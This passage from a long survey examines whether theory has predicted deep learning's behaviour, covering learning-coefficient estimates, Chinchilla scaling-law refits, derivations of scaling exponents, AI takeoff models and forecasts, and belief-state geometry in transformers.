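In 2023, Joar Skalse also objected that, even for a Bayesian learner, the theory explains why solutions with a low $\lambda$ are favored but not why those solutions work in the real world. The theorems would still hold for a model whose low-$\lambda$ solutions were useless. Wilson's compression bounds have the same gap, since they don't explain why networks trained on real data compress well.

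### Estimating the coefficient

Exact coefficients are known for very few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) calculates them for models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) can offer only upper limits for some solutions of three-layer networks. For anything larger, researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. A sampler wanders at random near the trained parameters $w^*$, with a pull toward low loss and a tether that keeps it close. The estimate is

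$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss along the way} - L(w^*)\big)$$

where $n\beta$ sets how strong the pull toward low loss is. In a direction where the loss rises as $w^2$, the average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ however steep the curve is, so that direction adds ½ to the estimate. A direction where the loss rises as $w^4$ adds ¼, and a flat direction adds nothing.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose learning coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained an image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

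That fits the theory's claim that a lower coefficient means better generalization. But sharpness looked equally promising as a predictor of generalization, and it often turned out to reflect the learning rate instead. An experiment that lowers the coefficient by raising the learning rate can't rule out that the same is true of the coefficient.

The sampler is also not guaranteed to work. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence theorems for such samplers apply only if the gradient does not grow too fast. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows too fast for any $N$ above 1. In their tests, the standard sampler gave estimates that were too low at the most singular solutions, and samplers with adaptive step sizes gave estimates that were too high at typical ones. Every sampler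 could be accurate at some step size. One of the adaptive samplers gives impossibly large estimates when its steps are too big, so researchers can spot the error without knowing the true coefficient, but the standard sampler can give wrong estimates that look plausible.

Proponents reply that the order of the estimates matters more than their values. The toy model supports this. At its most singular solutions, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient, but still in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland also found that the better samplers usually ranked deep linear networks correctly. Nobody can check the order in a large language model, because the true coefficients are unknown.

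### Five stages of a small transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the estimates to find stages in the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. They plotted the coefficient over time, marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly leveled off, and then looked for changes in what the model was doing.

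| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which words tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | "Induction heads" formed, which find an earlier copy of the current word and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant |

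A second, smaller transformer, trained on regression problems, also went through five stages. Hoogland and colleagues matched four of them to changes in behavior or structure. Measurements of curvature in that model did not reveal the same boundaries between stages.

This is a weak advance prediction, because the coefficient was used to predict when something would change but not what. A model that is learning quickly is always changing in some way, so anyone who searches each stage for a change is likely to find one. In a stricter test, someone would look for changes in both the original stages and stages with randomly drawn boundaries, without knowing which were which.

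The theory also doesn't fully explain why the coefficient $\lambda$ fell while the model was forming its previous-word heads, or why it fell for long periods in the regression model. In the theory's standard account, switches lower the loss and raise the coefficient. A fall in $\lambda$ would still lower $nL+\lambda\ln n$ if the loss stayed constant, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They describe the link between Bayesian switches and the stages they found as an analogy.

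Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, made more specific predictions about the same kind of model. They estimated a coefficient for each attention head, separately on ordinary text and computer code. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text. They also correctly predicted the opposite for heads that had memorized phrases rare in code.

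One of the two induction heads had a much higher coefficient on code than the other, so they also predicted that this head would specialize in code-like patterns. When they switched off each head in turn, the examples on which the model's performance dropped most fitted this prediction. These are the clearest advance predictions in work applying singular learning theory to transformers. But the predictions depend on treating the coefficient as a measure of how much information a head holds about some data, and none of them follows from a theorem about Bayesian learning.

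### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published versions from throughout training. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used it to test a link between the learning coefficient and compression. If a model has a large volume of good parameters, one should be able to round its parameters coarsely without leaving that volume. With $d$ parameters and an allowed rise of $\varepsilon$ in the loss, their argument gives the number of bits needed for each parameter as about

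$$b = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, researchers rounded each parameter more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of allowed values per parameter at that point rose almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 over the model versions they chose for the fit.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the relationship, but the rest of the match is weaker than it looks. The formula predicts that the coefficient is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of allowed values, but the straight line relates the coefficient to the number of values itself. The coefficient and the number of values also both rise during training, so almost anything that grows steadily during training would have correlated well with the coefficient. Urdshals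 and colleagues found that a plot against the training step looks much the same.

The sizes don't match. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds for all the models. With $\lambda = 500$, $d = 6.9$ billion and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, while choosing between just two values takes one bit. The formula holds only for very small $\varepsilon$, so it might fail at 0.5 even with the true coefficient. But Urdshals and colleagues list the estimates themselves among the "unrealistic values for large networks".

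They also acknowledge that the estimate changes with $\beta$, although $\beta$ should cancel out in principle. The theoretically correct value of $\beta$ makes the estimates too unstable to use. Their reply draws on *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), in which $\beta$ sets the level of detail at which an estimate describes the loss, so comparing versions of one model at the same $\beta$ is still fair. This is a reasonable defense of the comparisons, but it means giving up on measuring the $\lambda$ in Watanabe's theorems.

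### Removing parts of a billion-parameter model

While Urdshals and colleagues measured whole models, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured all 144 attention heads and other components of the billion-parameter version of Pythia at 154 points in training. They gave the model strings of nested brackets to complete, and removed or altered the outputs of components to find which ones it used for the task. Then they checked whether the same components could be identified from the geometric measurements.

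With standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighborhood of the trained model. When the penalty for moving away from the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the sampler's measurements reflected little except the penalty.

Ji and colleagues therefore allowed only parameter changes that preserved the predictions. Within that region, the loss was almost exactly a parabola, and Fisher information alone gives the estimate:

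$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the Fisher information in direction $i$, and $s$ grows with the strength of the pull toward low loss and the size of the region. A direction adds nearly ½ if $\mu_i$ is well above $1/s$ and almost nothing if $\mu_i$ is well below it. Adding the next correction to the parabola changed the total by about 0.03% at a typical setting.

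The total never leveled off as $s$ increased. At the largest values tested, raising $s$ tenfold multiplied the total by about four, because weaker and weaker constraints began to contribute. If the model had some firmly constrained directions and some free ones, the total would have leveled off at the learning coefficient. At this scale, the number researchers report as the learning coefficient therefore depends on where they set the threshold.

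Still, at the end of training, components with higher estimates tended to be the ones whose removal most changed the predictions on the bracket task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not worked out which components mattered.

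## Can theory predict how AI improves with scale and over time?

Watanabe's formula implies that a Bayesian learner's excess loss is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so ten times as much data should cut it by 90%. The simplest bounds in statistical learning theory shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls with more data in real networks for translation, speech recognition, language modeling and image recognition. The error fell as a power of the amount of data, as theory suggested, but the exponent was between 0.07 and 0.35 instead of 0.5 or 1. At 0.07, ten times as much data cuts the error by only 15%.

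A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations). Researchers choose the form of the equation and fit its constants to measurements, so a scaling law can forecast the next model's loss without explaining why loss follows that equation.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted separate laws for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

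$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Each law holds when the other quantity isn't limiting performance. Making a model ten times as large multiplies its loss by $10^{-0.076}$, a reduction of 16%. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most of their extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times as large and train on only 1.9 times as much text.

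They noticed that their laws couldn't all hold forever. Under this recipe, the data grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss possible under the data law. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and fitted one equation with five constants:

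$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Their values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The constant $E$ is a floor that no amount of size or data can get below, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

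DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so the two models require nearly the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every task, scoring 67.5% on a broad exam called MMLU compared with Gopher's 60%. They had made a quantitative forecast in advance about a system like those in use, and Kaplan's law implied a different choice of model size and training data.

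Much of the disagreement with Kaplan came from details of measurement, and two groups explained it without needing a theory of learning. In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced it largely to the fact that Kaplan left out the parameters that represent words, which make up a big share of a small model. Tomer Porian and colleagues pointed to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warmup, and optimizer settings that didn't suit every model size.

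### Three fits to the Chinchilla data

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and training data in three ways. For Gopher's compute budget, the first two methods gave optimal sizes of 67 and 63 billion parameters, while the third, a fitted equation, gave 40 billion.

Fitting five constants is difficult. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Hoffmann's method, which compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and gives outliers less weight. The method runs an optimizer from each of the 4,500 points on a grid of starting values and keeps the best result.

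In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that Hoffmann's constants didn't fit them. The optimizer had stopped too early because of how Hoffmann's team had scaled the error. Their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. Rounding the constants for print added further error, lowering the recommended model size from about 40 billion parameters to 32 billion.

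*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, made to check its authors' software, which uses only the 217 smaller runs. The last two columns below are calculated from each set of constants:

| Fit | Floor $E$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Best size for Gopher's budget | Predicted loss of Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 1.94 |
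| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 72 billion | 1.97 |
| Smaller runs only | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 124 billion | 2.02 |

The three fits agree on Chinchilla's loss to within about 4%, but the model sizes they recommend differ by a factor of four. This disagreement has limited importance for engineers because the loss is nearly flat around the best size. By Besiroglu's constants, choosing 32 billion parameters instead of 72 billion would raise the loss by less than 0.01. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much changes to the original analysis alter its advice and concluded that the advice is robust.

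The differences matter for explaining the constants. A theorist who derived a data exponent of 0.28 in 2022 would have matched the published value but not the corrected one.

### Forecasting a loss and forecasting a score

Kaplan's trend continued with only small deviations up to GPT-3, which used about a hundred times more compute than the models the trend was fitted to. OpenAI gave a stricter demonstration with GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted $L = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is loss and $C$ is compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code.

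Scores on tasks are less predictable, partly because a steady rise in a model's accuracy on each token can produce a sharp rise in its score. Suppose a task requires 20 tokens in a row to be right. As accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly are steady improvements measured with a strict scoring rule like this one.

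Even then, anyone who knew the rule could predict the score. Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict, as Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024, because a model picks the right option only if it rates it above the wrong ones, and the probability it gives to particular wrong options doesn't follow from its overall loss. OpenAI used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but it also reported a task on which models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between loss and ability, since it can raise a model's abilities without lowering its pretraining loss.

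### Where could the exponent come from?

Several theories explain why the loss should follow a power law at all. They differ in what sets the exponent.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that how fast the loss falls as a network grows depends on the dimension $d$ of the data, the number of independent ways realistic examples vary. A network with $N$ parameters can divide the space of examples into about $N$ regions, each about $N^{-1/d}$ across. If the network fits a flat surface in each region, its error there is proportional to the square of the region's width. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as $N^{-4/d}$. Small experiments with data of known dimension roughly matched this prediction.

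For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while Hoffmann's 0.34 implies about 12. Most of that difference arises because Hoffmann's equation subtracts the floor $E$ before measuring the slope and Kaplan's doesn't.

Another explanation is that models learn separate skills, the most useful ones first. In a 2023 version by Eric Michaud and colleagues, the $k$-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills incurs loss only on the rest, so its loss is proportional to $n^{-a}$. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the exponent for size is $a$. If a skill must appear some fixed number of times in the data before a model learns it, then $n$ grows with the amount of data $D$ as $D^{1/(1+a)}$, and the exponent for data is $a/(1+a)$. Hutter had derived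 the same data exponent in 2021 for a learner that only memorizes.

This theory predicts that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for size. Hoffmann's size exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25 for data, not far from the published 0.28. But Besiroglu's refit gives 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size, which contradicts the prediction. The theory could still be right if rare skills take more parameters than common ones, because the number of skills a network learns would then grow more slowly than its size.

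Superposition is a third candidate. A network whose internal vectors have $m$ entries can represent many more than $m$ features if the features' directions overlap a little. The squared overlap of two random directions averages $1/m$. In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used this to argue that the loss from interference between features should fall as $1/m$ for a wide range of data. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, $m$. If depth and width grow in proportion, this loss should fall with parameter count with an exponent of about ⅓, close to the fitted 0.34 and 0.35.

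That match is less impressive than it looks because the other two theories can also produce 0.34, with 12 dimensions or $a = 0.34$. Superposition at least has no number to adjust once the shape of the network is given. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments by Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues in which models trained on random walks through graphs showed power-law scaling although the data contained no explicit power law, so the shape of the curve can't always come from a power law in the data.

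### How far back can a model look?

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two measurements of the text. Their argument is about how many earlier tokens a model can put to use:

1. The next token gets easier to predict as a reader sees more of what came before. With $n$ earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty, measured above its floor, falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
2. Tokens far apart are less closely related. The strongest correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-c}$.
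3. A sample of $D$ tokens gives these correlations only up to random noise of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. A model can't learn to use a correlation weaker than the noise, so it can look back only as far as $n^*$, where $(n^*)^{-c} = 1/\sqrt{D}$. That gives $n^* = D^{1/(2c)}$.
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty left at $n^*$, which is proportional to $D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$.

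They measured $\gamma$ and $c$ on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $c$ | Predicted exponent $\gamma/(2c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, the theory predicts that training on ten times as much text lets a model use text from 3.7 times further back and cuts its excess loss by about 35%. The slopes of the measured learning curves were compatible with the predictions on both datasets, and no constants were adjusted to make the predictions fit.

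The theory also passed a more detailed test. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate learning curve for each number $n$ of earlier tokens used to make predictions. The theory predicts that these curves will all have the same shape once the data axis is divided by $n^{2c}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^{\gamma}$. They did, and for most models the match got visibly worse when the exponents moved outside roughly the measured range. One Llama-style model was an exception, with curves that lined up better at a $c$ of 0.6 to 0.7.

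Step 4, the bridging assumption, may not hold for every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would need far too much data to use long contexts. They checked it for predictions from up to 12 earlier tokens and found that errors at context lengths the model could already use shrank faster than the total loss.

The prediction depends partly on the networks themselves. Nobody can count enough 30-word sequences to measure $\gamma$ directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models. Predicting the exponent for a new dataset would therefore require training a good model on it first. Other kinds of model gave the same value, including one that isn't a neural network, so $\gamma$ probably describes the text. Rescaling the raw loss also treats the floor as zero, which seems harmless over this range,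 but Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents differ because of this same choice.

The largest models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations between tokens follow one power law at distances up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the first. If the theory is right, the slope of the learning curve should change once there is enough data for models to use context beyond 32 tokens. The early part of the curve can't predict this change, so checking for it would be a good test of the theory.

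Cagnetta and colleagues say their theory is the first to predict such exponents for language models trained on natural text. Two months later, Simon and colleagues cited it as recent progress but concluded that no framework can yet predict the exponents robustly from the data and architecture in realistic settings. They think the exponents may also depend on the architecture and optimizer. Both claims can be true because Cagnetta's result covers only one of the two exponents in Hoffmann's equation, on two small datasets.

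### The infinity point

Scaling laws relate loss to resources, not to time. Forecasting when AI will reach some level also requires knowing how fast resources will grow and methods will improve, and AI may itself speed that up. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" but gave no equation for how fast it would happen.

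Ray Solomonoff, the inventor of the universal prior, wrote one in 1985. Let $C$ be the effective size of the computer science community, counting machines that do research, and let $x$ be the computing power a dollar buys. People spend a fixed sum $R$ each year on such machines, and computing improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = R\,x \qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = A\,C$$

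With a fixed community of researchers, computing power per dollar, $x$, grows exponentially, as it had for decades. Once machines join the community, they help make computing cheaper, which makes it possible to add more machines. Suppose $x$ doubles every two years at first, and the first year's spending adds machines equivalent to a tenth of the community. In the equations, $x$ and the size of the community then both become infinite after about seven years. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point" and noted that an infinity like this usually means the equations are no longer valid.

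His equations don't include any slowdown in research as the easy discoveries run out. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

### Returns to research effort

Most current models of an AI takeoff add that drag, borrowing an equation from the economics of growth. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software and $E_r$ the research effort. Then

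$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,E_r^{\lambda}\,S^{-b}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so $E_r$ is proportional to $S$ and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-b}$. The result depends on whether the ratio $r = \lambda/b$ is above or below 1. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a first doubling that takes one year:

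| $b$ | $r$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | Progress keeps slowing |

A modest change in $b$ therefore makes the difference between an explosion and a slowdown. Economists' data don't settle the value. If effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Using an equation much like Hoffmann's, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given language-model loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubles every year, the eight-month estimate gives an $r$ of 1.5, and the plausible range gives values from 0.86 to 2.4. Tom Davidson and Tom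 Houlden's 2025 takeoff model draws $r$ from a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The equation also assumes that AI researchers can make progress without more chips. Research needs experiments, and if those experiments need ever more compute, additional AI researchers will mostly be waiting for it. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' spending how easily researchers can replace compute. One version of their equation implied that the two are good substitutes, and another implied that they are hardly substitutes at all.

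The conclusions of these models follow logically from their assumptions, but they mostly restate the value chosen for $r$. The models are useful for showing which number to measure.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines extrapolation with a model of this kind. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, the original model estimated the compute needed for this milestone partly from time horizons measured by the evaluator METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about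 every seven months since 2019.

Forecasters have to judge what horizon an Automated Coder needs, because no measurement of past models can determine it. Raising the requirement from a working month to a working year takes 3.6 more doublings, which would delay the predicted arrival by about two years at the trend's rate of seven months per doubling.

The group's forecasts have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the timelines slightly and added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work. In November, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened them sharply. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.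 Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt reported the same month that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

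Yet AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, while about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. These figures are consistent if coding isn't the main bottleneck. If coding takes a third of researchers' time and becomes ten times faster, research overall speeds up by only 43%. The gain is even smaller if people must keep correcting the code.

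On November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This may not contradict the October finding that overall progress had not accelerated noticeably, because he may have meant that AI contributed a lot, not that progress sped up. If discoveries are getting harder, a lab could need AI tools just to maintain its pace. Google also released four models between October 13 and November 18, but its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. That spending is another good explanation for a faster schedule.

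Staff impressions are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up a lab's work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to prefer outside evidence to what a lab chief says in an interview or a forecaster's estimate of one lab's speed-up.

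Google's finding doesn't refute the takeoff models, because their equation for an explosion applies when AI does nearly all the research, and people still steer most of Google's code changes. The November forecast wouldn't confirm the models even if it came true, because simply extrapolating time horizons could give a similar date. A clearer test would be a period in which AI did almost all of a lab's research while the lab's stock of chips stayed the same. The lab could then measure $r$ by timing successive doublings of its software's efficiency, but no lab is likely to hold its chips fixed just for the experiment.

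## Has theory predicted what is inside a trained network?

A scaling law predicts a network's loss but doesn't describe how the network achieves it. Other theories predict what happens inside a network, such as which patterns it learns first, what shapes its internal vectors form, or what information it must hold. Researchers have mostly tested these theories on small networks and artificial data, because in those cases they can calculate the right answer beforehand.

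### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, since multiplying matrices together gives another matrix. Its training is still complicated, because the layers' weights multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out exactly how training proceeds from certain starting weights.

Take two weights in a row, $a$ and $b$, whose product should become $s$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, so with very small steps each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error. If they start out equal, the product $u = ab$ follows

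$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

$u$ grows slowly while it is tiny, then faster, then levels off at $s$. Saxe and colleagues showed that training a network with one hidden layer follows separate copies of this equation, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs, with $s$ as the strength of the pattern. As Simon and colleagues explain, the solution requires inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction, and starting weights that line up with the patterns.

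Suppose two patterns have strengths 3 and 1, and $u$ starts at 0.001 for both. The network has learned 90% of the strong pattern by time 1.70 but doesn't reach 10% of the weak one until 2.35. It therefore learns the patterns in steps, starting with the strongest.

Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 1,000 outputs on invented items arranged in a family tree, like animals and plants. The broadest divisions of the tree are the strongest patterns in the data. The measured curves followed the formula closely even when the weights started at small random values, and a network with tanh units behaved similarly.

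Psychologists had already seen networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so the theory's account of that order was partly an after-the-fact explanation. The theory also predicted in advance that, with suitable starting weights, a much deeper linear network need not take more steps to train. This held for networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too, but nobody has an equally general way to calculate a pattern's strength from the data for those networks.

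### The shape of a belief

A hidden Markov model is an imaginary machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, all with fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only the tokens can't know the current state. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study prediction in chaotic systems, shows that the best possible predictor has to keep track of a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. After a token $x$, the belief $\eta$ becomes

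$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One such machine, Mess3, has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. An observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After an A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they become 36%, 59% and 5%. Each such set of probabilities, or belief, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so after many tokens the possible beliefs form a fractal, a shape made of ever smaller copies of itself.

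In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next token would contain this fractal. Their network had four layers and carried 64 numbers at each position in its residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. They fitted a linear formula from those 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the formula, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

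Mess3 is a weak test because its beliefs are a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so any network that stored accurate next-token probabilities in linear form would contain the same fractal. Shai and colleagues' second machine, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, is a better test because many of its 36 beliefs lead to identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's internal vectors matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The match required combining the vectors from all the layers, since no single layer held the full shape. The theory allows for that, because the last layer can discard whatever doesn't affect the next token.

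The mathematics requires the information to be present somewhere in the network, but doesn't require it to have a linear form. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the exclusive-or task without a linear form. The proof covers recurrent networks, which pass a single state from token to token, and only suggests that the same holds for transformers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out how attention changes the ideal updates.

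The theory may also explain an older finding. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal vectors. Shai and colleagues point out that the position in such games determines what can happen next, so beliefs correspond to positions. But a belief includes a probability for every possible position, which is far too many to fit in the network's vectors. The theory doesn't yet predict how a network would compress these probabilities.

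### Five machines at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small machines in parallel and merged their outputs into a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data marked which part of a token came from which machine. Each machine has a three-dimensional state, so a network would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions to track every combination of states, but $5 \times 2 = 10$ to track each machine separately.

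The trained network used about 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation, whereas tracking every combination would have taken 135. When the researchers tied the machines together, so that tracking them separately lost information, networks still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions later.

The gap between 10 and 135 makes this a clear test of one theory against another, but a third explanation also gives a number close to 10. A transformer's last layer produces logarithms of probabilities, which add up for independent machines. Three machines with three outputs each and two with four therefore need at most $3\times2 + 2\times3 = 12$ dimensions, even if the network stores only its next-token predictions.

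### Belief shapes in ordinary language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for beliefs in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models, which had not been trained on the hidden machines, with 20,000 letters from a machine, such as "F Q V F Q". They then fitted the linear formula to the models' activations late in the sequence. They used 40 machines, 30 of which they designed for the study.

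The formula recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Some of this fit is weak evidence for the theory, because for most kinds of machine, activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave a surprisingly high $R^2$. The theory's correct prediction of where the activations would hold more than next-token predictions is more convincing. For each machine, Balcells and colleagues calculated how much of the belief can't be recovered from those predictions. The extra information they measured in the activations usually tracked this amount closely, with correlations of 0.85 or more in most comparisons. When they replaced the belief inside a model with a different one, the model's output shifted to fit the new belief.

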